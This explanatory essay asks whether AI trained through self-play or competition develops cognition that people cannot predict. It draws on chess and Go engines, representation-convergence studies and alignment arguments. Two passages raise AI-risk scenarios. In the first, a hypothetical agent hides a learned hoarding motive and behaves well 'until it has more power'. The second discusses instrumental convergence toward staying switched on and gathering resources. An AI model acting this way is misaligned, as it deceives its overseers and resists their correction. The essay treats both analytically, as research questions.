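# Does AI trained on adversarial or strategic tasks develop thinking that people cannot predict?

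## What it means to predict an AI system

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves, and the best engines have long been stronger than the best humans. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 of their engine as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. A person playing against such an engine can predict before the game starts that he will lose, but he cannot reliably predict its next move, because if he could, he would make those moves himself and play as well as it does.

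Many AI systems learn by competing against other programs or copies of themselves. Some researchers expect this training to produce goals and ways of reasoning that no human would anticipate, while others expect the results to stay recognisable. The dispute is confusing partly because "predict" can refer to several abilities: naming a system's next action, forecasting the result of its actions, or knowing what it will pursue once conditions change. People also often use the word for explaining an action they have already seen, which is not prediction.

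### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls the chess player's state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, but when he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell told him that nobody could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not intuit its moves because it played better than they did. They still knew that it would steer towards winning positions, because they understood the criterion by which it chose its moves.

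The article uses a thought experiment to distinguish this from ordinary ignorance about the moves plus some confidence about the score. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On each turn, the observer has the same expectations about both programs' moves, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

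The observer also learns different things from a surprising move, depending on which program played it. If Deep Blue plays *z* when the observer expected *x*, then EU[*z*] > EU[*x*], where EU is Deep Blue's own estimate of how good a move is. The most likely reason is that *z* is better than the observer had realised. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has probably drawn a bad move. An observer with unlimited computing power could never be in this position, because he could work out every continuation, and his beliefs about the result would follow from his beliefs about the moves.

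Ordinary chess players could predict an engine's move much better than chance by guessing the move they would play themselves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared engines with ordinary players on the website Lichess. According to a blog summary of the work, *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), Stockfish chose the same move as the human 33 to 41% of the time for players rated between 1100 and 1999. A blind guess among the thirty or so legal moves in a typical position would be right about 3% of the time.

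Elite players match engines more often. ChessBase (2022) reported that Ian Nepomniachtchi's moves agreed with an engine's first choice 78% of the time on average across a Candidates tournament, although its tool raises the figure by counting agreement with any one of several engines. Errors also compound, so someone who predicts each move with 40% accuracy has about a one in ten thousand chance of predicting ten in a row, if the moves are treated as independent.

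The argument assumes that whoever could predict the engine could play like it, which can be tested. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million human games, then trained neural networks to predict those evaluations, some 15 billion of them. To choose a move, the networks predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move and play the one with the highest value, without explicitly searching through future moves. Although its predictions were imperfect, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was still weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, it rated 2299 to Stockfish's 2711, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to score about 90% of the points.

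The principle does not apply to small closed games such as noughts and crosses, where an ordinary adult can already play perfectly and a superior mind could do no better. It also applies only to people working unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the qualification "without machine aid", and a reader's comment beneath it objects that one could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is true, though running a second copy of the program would be easier. But a copy gives the next move without any reason for it, and only for positions that somebody thought to try. That is enough for chess, but less help with a system that will face situations its developers never imagined.

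An unforeseen action also doesn't show that the system is cleverer than the person it surprised. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program may search possibilities people seldom consider while being less competent than they are overall. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit that description. Some processes are hard to predict even though they involve no competence. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* examines a ball bouncing between three round disks on an idealised table. The ball's motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the first shot grow with each bounce, so a more skilful observer could predict its path only slightly better.

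### Knowing what a system is after

To predict the result a system will reach, you need to know its goal and have some confidence in its competence. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at any junction, but you can predict that you will arrive, because you know he wants you to catch your flight and can find the way. You would be just as sure of arriving if he had started from another house and made entirely different turns.

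One commenter on the essay thought this was unremarkable. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right. Anything that adjusts its actions to reach a target, even something without a mind, has predictable results and unpredictable actions.

Knowing a system's goal lets you predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. If a friend is driving you to the airport, you can be sure of getting there without knowing whether your friend will run a red light on the way. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules define everything that counts as winning and nothing else is at stake. Outside games, people usually care about many things besides the goal.

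A forecast can also be accurate on average but useless for a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can check the map before deciding whether to get in. Another system's failures follow no pattern in road shape or weather, so the passenger has only the average to go on. Predictability is also different from reliability, because a failure can itself be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) observes. A car that always fails in fog is easier to use safely than one that fails rarely but in any conditions.

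All of this assumes that the observer is right about the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they built it in. The developers of a trained system choose what to reward, but they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. Suppose a driving system is trained only in cities where the airport is beside the main railway station. It might have learned to drive to the airport or to the station, and nobody could tell which from its journeys there. In a city where the two are ten miles apart, it could drive skilfully to the wrong one. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its trainers intended. An observer who applies Vingean reasoning to the wrong goal will confidently predict the wrong result, and a more competent system will more reliably reach a result the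 observer did not expect.

### Explaining an action afterwards

In April 2025 Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines in the world, played White against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. Stockfish rated its position as a virtually certain win. Leela then gave up its queen, a move Stockfish had failed to predict. The Spectator printed the game, and its chess columnist needed only a sentence to explain that Black had built a fortress, a position that White's heavy pieces could not enter. The columnist remarked that humans can readily see this, though Stockfish could not detect it. Stockfish still won the match.

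A harder case is a system that can win by means people would not recognise as a solution even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky calls such a system strongly uncontainable. He gives the example of showing someone in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. That person would understand cooling a house by running cool river water over its surfaces, but would not see how the air conditioner could work without knowing the physics behind it. He could presumably learn the physics, so a solution that people would not recognise in advance may still be one they could later understand.

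Explaining a move can mean showing why it was good or showing how the network arrived at it. The fortress explains why the queen sacrifice was a good move, but not what happened inside Leela's network that led to it. The network may have computed nothing that resembles the idea of a fortress. According to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), no existing chess engine can explain its moves. Interpretability is the study of what a network computes, by examining and altering its internal activity. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of activity in a chess network that appears whenever a king is exposed, then suppress the pattern and see whether the chosen move changes.

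### How the systems learn

Most of the systems in this dispute learn at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it to repeat those that earned reward. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) recalls how a simple neural network learned in 2013 to play Atari video games from just the pixels on the screen.

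In self-play, a system does its reinforcement learning against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, over millions of games according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Its forerunner, AlphaGo, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained on another program's answers needs a strong program to exist already, and is unlikely to do much better than that program, so it has little room to develop abilities that nobody knew about. Self-play matters here because the system learns without another program's answers, so that program's skill doesn't limit its own.

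Multi-agent training is the broader category in which several learning systems share an environment, so each is part of the others' task. If a developer trains a group of agents to play an online team game, the problem changes slightly for an agent's teammates and rivals whenever that agent improves.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent, a role that some researchers describe as a persona, or a character the model can simulate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct went through both stages, learning to follow instructions in the second. It also plays passable chess, and Ruoss and colleagues list its rating against other programs as 1755. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer to a math problem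 or code that passes its tests.

Many of these models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15 may write that it is 20 minutes to 10:00, another hour to 11:00 and 15 minutes after that, and then answer 95 minutes. The chain of thought reads like an explanation, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that language models can produce human-like explanations that are not the actual ones.

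### Opponents, partners and altered inputs

The effect of competition on a learner depends on how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In chess, for example, if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always sum to zero. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward and must coordinate. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. If a seller will take anything above £5,000 for a car and a buyer will pay up to £7,000, both gain from a sale at a price in between, but each extra pound for one comes from the other.

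A two-player zero-sum game has a best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent, so strong play need not depend on knowing the opponent's habits. Coordination can depend on knowing what the other players will do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and it works equally well if both keep left or both keep right. They need a convention, an arbitrary shared rule that works only because the other players follow it too. Someone who knows the drivers' goal and trusts their competence can predict that drivers used to one another will pass safely, but can't tell from the goal which side they will choose. Similarly, agents that train together may settle on conventions that an outsider could not deduce from the task, however well they understood it.

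"Adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe training against an opponent with its own aims, as in chess self-play. It can also describe training on inputs altered to cause errors. For example, developers may change a few pixels in a photograph of a road sign so that an image classifier misreads it, then add the photograph to the training data with the correct label to make the classifier harder to fool. The dispute about unfamiliar minds mainly concerns training against opponents. Both meanings apply when researchers train one program to find positions in which another, otherwise strong program blunders.

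### What "cognition" covers

"Thinking" here covers a system's goals, its internal concepts (the distinctions its network represents, such as whether a king is exposed) and its methods of reasoning (how it gets from an input to an action). A system can be strange in one of these and ordinary in another. McIlroy-Young and colleagues observe that AI systems often approach problems differently from people, which may make them hard to interpret and learn from. Stockfish pursues checkmate, a goal every chess player understands, but on the fastest hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second, which no person can do. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained pursues the same goal without explicit search.

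Researchers can study an AI system's goals, concepts and methods, in the sense used here, without deciding whether the system is conscious. These show up in its behaviour across varied conditions and in measurements of its network's activity.

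## Arguments for and against unfamiliar minds

Researchers who expect AI systems to be strange and those who expect them to be recognisable are often discussing different parts of cognition. The first group mostly points to goals and methods of reasoning, while the best-measured evidence for resemblance concerns concepts. Both groups could be right about the same system, because it might sort the world into much the same categories as people do and still pursue a goal that no person would.

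### The space of possible minds

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits of information could specify. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion such minds. He argues that human minds all lie close together in this space because people share one basic brain design. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complex organ that depends on many genes works reliably only if nearly everyone carries them. A trait that every human has might still be missing from almost all other possible minds. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not expect an AI to have a trait merely because all humans have it.

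Human minds occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, but this doesn't mean that any particular AI will be alien, because training does not pick a mind at random. Almost all possible strings of 300 letters are gibberish, yet newspapers contain readable English. The best reply is that training doesn't aim at human minds either. Evolution is the only process known to have produced a human mind, and it worked on different material and a different problem. Anyone who expects AI to think like people therefore needs to explain what would steer training towards human minds.

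If many very different designs can do the same job and nothing narrows which one training settles on, two separately trained systems should differ from each other about as much as either differs from people. If they turn out alike, something about the task, the data or the training method has narrowed the choice, though both systems could still be unfamiliar to people.

### Limits that machines don't share

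Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that familiar features of human thought are solutions to limits on time, computation and communication. A person gets less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, has one brain of fixed capacity, and can't copy its contents into another brain. People therefore learn from a few examples because they can't wait for thousands, break problems into parts because they can't solve them whole, and teach and talk because they have no more direct way to share what they know. A machine without these limits doesn't need the same solutions, so it could lack these features and still be intelligent.

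The difference in experience is very large. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

He applies the point about computation to Go. Experts had remarked that AI play sometimes seemed alien because they couldn't identify the goal behind a move. A person who can't calculate far ahead picks a subgoal, such as securing a corner, and plays towards it. A program with far more computation can choose a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning much later, and there may be no subgoal to find. The Rubik's cube shows the same contrast. Computers have established that it can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers take around 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have recognisable stages, such as finishing one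 side first. The shortest solutions have little such structure.

The argument is less decisive for Go than for the cube, because no computer can plan a whole game of Go from the first move to the last. A Go program also has to judge unfinished positions, and its method for doing so may serve some of the same purposes as a human player's subgoals. Language models complicate the argument in another way. They learn from text by people who had all three limits, so they could pick up habits of thought they don't need. But this fits Griffiths's argument reasonably well, because he claims only that machines may lack human traits where they lack human limits. He expects machines to resemble people more when they face those limits, for example when a program has to adapt to a new user from a handful of interactions.

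Researchers could test this by restricting the computation a Go program uses for each move and asking experts whether its moves become easier to explain. They would need to compare programs of equal strength, since weak play may look familiar because people see so much of it.

### Problems that learners set one another

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary version of Go with only one player, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put them all along the edge of the board. Once a program that learns by trial and error finds this solution, it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent, with the same board and stones, creates a problem that gets harder whenever the opponent improves.

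Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind use the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of ever harder problems that learning agents create for one another as they improve. They hypothesize that competition and cooperation can generate such sequences, and that under certain conditions the problems keep growing more complex, so agents have to keep accumulating innovations.

Agents trained together can be hard to predict. Developers write the reward and the rules of the environment, but most of the difficulty comes from the other agents, whose behaviour no developer writes. Developers can therefore infer little from the reward about which skills will emerge. Some alignment researchers predict that the most interesting behaviour of agents trained together will be behaviour nobody directly rewarded.

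Suppose a developer trains a group of agents in a virtual world and rewards each one only for the food it gathers. At first, an agent gathers more by walking to food faster. Once they are all equally fast, an agent that has learned how long a bush takes to ripen can arrive before the others. Two agents that can signal to each other can then guard a bush together and keep a lone forager away. The lone foragers now do better if they form their own alliance or learn to fake the signals. By this stage, the agents have a crude theory of how their world works, a means of communication and shifting alliances, even though they were rewarded only for gathering food.

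The agents' motives may have changed as well. Hoarding might have been rewarded in so many situations that an agent came to value it for its own sake. Suppose the developer then briefly trains this agent to run a company, where hoarding is unwelcome. The training might remove the motive, or the agent might keep it and behave well until it has more power. The developer would see a good chief executive in both cases. Those who fear the second outcome argue that it requires only one extra inference by the agent, whereas removing the motive requires undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time. The developer could reward obedience to human instructions much earlier, but an agent might then learn to obey only because obedience brings food.

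All this assumes that the agent can reason about its own situation and that its motive remains separate from the skills around it. These assumptions may not hold. The example is also odd evidence for unfamiliar minds, because nearly everything in it is familiar. People and many other animals forage, signal and form alliances, and the story is modelled on human evolution. Nobody could deduce the behaviour from the reward alone, but someone who also knew a little about how animals compete for food could guess much of it.

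The best reply is that such guesses are general. An observer might foresee that the agents will signal without knowing what the signals will be. A simulated world can also offer opportunities that nature doesn't. For example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited flaws in their simulator's physics. So the argument gives us more reason to expect surprising details than alien goals.

A researcher could test whether an agent keeps acquiring new skills because its opponents keep learning, by holding the reward fixed and varying the opponents. If so, an agent training alone should soon stop acquiring new skills, one whose opponents keep learning should continue, and one whose opponents are frozen partway through training should stop improving.

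### Objectives that form during training

In that example, hoarding is an objective that nobody chose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues make the general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish the objective used to train a network from any objective that the network itself comes to represent. Training keeps whatever scores well. On a varied task, a network that searches through possible actions and ranks them by some internal criterion may score better than one that stores a separate response for every situation, so training could produce a network that searches. But the criterion only has to pick good actions in the situations that come up in training. It could differ from the developers' objective and favour quite different actions in other situations.

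Evolution is the usual example. It selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about food, company and status, and who use contraception.

The premise most open to doubt is that trained networks represent an objective at all. A network might contain thousands of rules of thumb that together produce sensible behaviour. Its "goal" would then be only an observer's summary, which may stop being accurate when conditions change. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues' argument would not describe the network accurately, although the network might be no easier to predict.

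A learned objective doesn't have to be alien, either. The driving system that learned to head for the railway station instead of the airport had the wrong goal, but one that people could easily understand. Its developers couldn't tell which of these two ordinary goals it had.

The argument predicts goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. But a system following rules of thumb could behave the same way. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found a pattern of activity inside the network that represented the goal, and if changing that pattern redirected the system's whole course of action.

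### Concepts that the world makes useful

Whether people could understand a learned objective depends partly on which concepts it involves. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the world limits which concepts are worth having. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that few of a thing's details matter at a distance. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their effect on an object across the room depends almost entirely on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A learner that needs to predict that effect but can't track every molecule benefits from learning those quantities. Wentworth conjectures that many everyday concepts, such as "tree", are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

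This argument is persuasive for physical objects but less clearly applies to games, where the whole board is in view and nothing happens at a distance. Which summary is useful also depends on how much detail the learner can handle, as Griffiths's point about computation suggests. Chess players think of a king as "exposed" because they can't examine every possible attack. A program that checks hundreds of millions of positions a second may have less use for the idea. Wentworth's argument may still hold for chess, because even that program cannot search the game to the end, and the rules may make some summaries better than others for every player. If they do, researchers should find something like the concept of an exposed king in a network that has never seen a human game.

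### Measuring agreement between networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and tests the idea with measurements. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world.

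A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may have different lengths and the numbers have no shared meaning. They can check whether both networks place the same inputs close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image and caption, they found the ten nearest images according to one model and the ten nearest captions according to the other, and counted how many image–caption pairs appeared on both lists. In symbols, the score for pair *i* is

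*s*(*i*) = |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

where *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours and *k* is the number in each, here ten. Averaging over all the pairs gives a figure between 0 and 1. If a photograph of a bus has three neighbours in common with its caption, that pair scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the highest alignment score between language and vision models was only about 0.16, which means they shared about 1.6 of ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, or 0.1 of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

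"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend to favour simple ways of fitting their data, which narrows the choice further.

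They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under their assumptions, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

which is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would produce. Now suppose that each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities. Real captions don't work this way, since "a dog on a beach" fits any number of photographs, and Huh and colleagues say that their proof covers only the one-to-one case.

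Huh and colleagues say their argument holds only for systems that have to do well at many tasks. For a single purpose, they say, there may be shortcuts, or even useful representations that are detached from reality. This second restriction matters more for systems trained on games, since a program trained only to win at Go is about as single-purpose as a system can be. They also point out that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems look human even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

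Later papers apply the hypothesis to systems more like agents and to human brains. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that networks that predict how an environment will change develop similar representations when they learn the same environment, within limits set by their architecture. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if size and competence push networks towards a representation that brains share, larger and more competent models should match recordings of brain activity better.

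### How much of the agreement survives

Other researchers soon questioned the measurements. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that agreement depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and how much information they share.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get bigger. A wider network produces more numbers for each input, and with a limited sample some measures detect similarity between unrelated lists of numbers. A deeper network has more layers, which creates more chances of a lucky match because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and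 counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall layout of all the inputs. The correction lowered its correlation with language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

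Koepke and colleagues then tested whether models still pick the same neighbours in larger collections. Among only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. Given millions of images, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Enlarging the collection to 15 million cut the agreement between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of a million or more. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the models share broad categories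 but arrange the finer detail differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies conflict largely because some use stricter tests than others. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the original image and are harder to match, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also attribute the weakened trend in CKA partly to how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers, and they consider convergence in overall layout an open question.

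Other objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes that agreement between networks implies a single underlying reality, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic account of why. The source of the evidence matters more for predicting AI systems. People took the photographs, chose which ones to put on Wikipedia and wrote the captions. Networks trained on this material seem to agree about broad categories, but that is weak evidence about a network that learns only from games against itself.

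### Shared concepts, different goals

An AI could share every human concept and still have different goals from people. A burglar and a homeowner both understand what a lock is for, and understanding it well makes the burglar more dangerous. Researchers who find human concepts in a network therefore learn what its goals could be about, but not which goals it has.

Shared concepts may not imply shared methods either. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each network at the first layer where they could predict from its activity, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average similarity on the CKA measure was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems in similar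 ways but differ in how they produce answers.

Some of the early agreement probably comes from the networks' design. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is among the measures that can rise with network size alone, and Usama and Chang report that untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 against one another. The steep fall in agreement afterwards is harder to dismiss, though a low score on one measure doesn't establish that the models reason differently.

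Mathematics may be a partial exception. In the other subjects, models were usually more alike on the problems most of them got wrong, but in mathematics they were more alike on the problems most of them got right. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs testing. If they are right, a demanding task with few good solutions could lead systems to similar methods, whatever their goals.

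### Competition and recognisable values

Showing that AIs' goals would resemble ours takes a separate argument, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge offered one in a keynote talk in December 2025. He was responding to the worry that AIs competing for resources would lose whatever values their developers had given them, because systems that cared only about acquiring resources would outcompete the rest. Millidge points out that human values also came out of fierce competition. Individuals who cooperate can beat those who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Cooperation breaks down when cheats prosper, so it also favoured anger at people who break the rules. Societies then developed these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. Millidge thinks that AIs competing under similar conditions might develop similar values.

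The conditions are demanding. The agents need roughly equal power and something to gain from dealing with one another. They must be able to remember past dealings and communicate reasonably well. They must also be able to cheat, since many human values exist to prevent cheating. Their computing power must be limited too. Millidge regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut that saves people from working out the consequences of every theft, and an AI that could work them out each time wouldn't need the rule.

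The standard mathematics of repeated games shows why memory matters. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat, but if only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If they meet only once, cheating earns more whatever the other agent does. Suppose instead that after each meeting they have a probability *p* of meeting again, and that neither will cooperate again after being cheated. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average, and cheating from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns at least as much whenever *p* is one half or more.

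One commenter on the talk objected that evolution could have solved the same problems with quite different social instincts, so AIs might cooperate in ways that people would hardly recognise. Another distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful, because someone who cooperates only because it is useful will stop when circumstances change. Others noted that AIs might build a cooperative society that excluded humans. Someone replying in the discussion conceded that competition produces good values only in some circumstances, and that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans.

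Millidge's argument gives little support for training on chess, because chess is zero-sum and the players have nothing to cooperate about. It applies better to larger groups of agents with some shared interests. Researchers could test it by removing the agents' memory of past partners, or by making one agent much stronger than the rest, and seeing whether cooperation declines. To find out whether the agents had anything like a value, researchers would have to see what the agents do when cooperation no longer benefits them.

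### Foreseeing means without knowing ends

People may be able to predict some of a system's behavior even if its goals are very strange. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that certain means are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system usually can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, and money or computing power would help with most goals. So systems with very different goals should tend to keep themselves running and gather resources.

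Suppose a system can reach any of ten outcomes. Switching itself off leads to one of them, and staying on leaves the other nine within reach. If the system is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. An observer could predict with 90% confidence that the system would stay on, without knowing which outcome it favoured.

The count has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because training doesn't produce goals at random. Developers who reward a system for stopping when told to are trying to make it prefer that outcome. The reply is that they can train it only in some situations, and any goal about the future that it acquires during training could give it a reason to keep running in others. That seems a fair concern, but its likelihood depends on the training and can't be determined from the count.

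Such forecasts are also imprecise. Chess players usually keep their queen because it helps with most plans, but the chess engine Leela gave its queen away to reach a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. Someone who knows that a system will probably gather resources still doesn't know how it will get them or what it will do with them. The forecast also doesn't show that the system's goals are like a human's.

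Researchers could test the idea by giving systems different goals in the same environment and checking whether they acquire the same things along the way. They should also check whether the systems stop acquiring those things once they no longer help with the goal. A system that continued would look more like the forager that became a chief executive, which had come to want resources for their own sake.

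## Strategies that self-play found and experts did not expect

The most famous cases of game-playing programs surprising experts date from 2016 to 2019. The experts failed to predict a single move in one case, the result of a match in another, and what a simulated world made possible in a third. People often cite these cases together as evidence that AI thinks in alien ways, although the surprises were of different kinds.

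### A stone on the fifth line

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a shoulder hit further in usually gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit, the 37th move of the game, on the fifth line.

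David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled in an interview that some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of AI surprising them, reprints his recollection and adds one from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. The colleague explaining the game there, who knew both Go and AlphaGo well, stopped talking for a moment. The staff then spent an hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

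*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because DeepMind had first trained it on human games. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points, so AlphaGo rated the move about thirty times less likely than if a human had picked a point at random. Its model of human play correctly implied that the move would surprise people. AlphaGo chose the move anyway because it also evaluated moves by their chance of winning.

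The players knew that AlphaGo was playing to win, but they failed to predict its next move. Some thought it more likely that its operator had made a mistake than that they had overlooked a good move.

They could make sense of the move afterwards. Silver says the stone became part of a pattern in the centre that won the game, and that players now consider such moves reasonable. He is not a neutral witness, and a single game can't show how much one move contributed to the win. Still, the move became part of ordinary Go knowledge, which suggests that people could understand it.

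### Human openings, found and then dropped

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo started from human games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017.

Over many centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences called joseki. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero found these sequences during its 40 days of training without having seen them, then stopped playing some of them as training continued and used alternatives that humans didn't know.

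Both sides of the dispute can use this. The rediscovery suggests that the game itself favours certain sequences, since there was no human example to copy. But a Go expert who examined the program partway through training, found it playing familiar joseki and concluded that it would go on playing like a human would have been wrong. Resemblance to people at one level of skill is weak evidence about the next level up. (Silver was speaking from memory in an interview, and his claim that the program found every human joseki is probably best read loosely.)

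*Hybrid social learning* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games and found that the human moves agreed more and more over time with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Some of this is recent copying, because agreement rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017. But the earlier rise can't be copying, so human players seem to have been slowly moving towards the program's style of play before it existed.

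In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves, which was less than he had expected. New openings had multiplied in the early twentieth century without any help from computers. His measures include the first two moves of the game, but changes to a corner sequence could come too late to appear there. Calling the openings as a whole "alien" seems exaggerated, but the word may be fair for particular sequences.

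### What Go players learned from the programs

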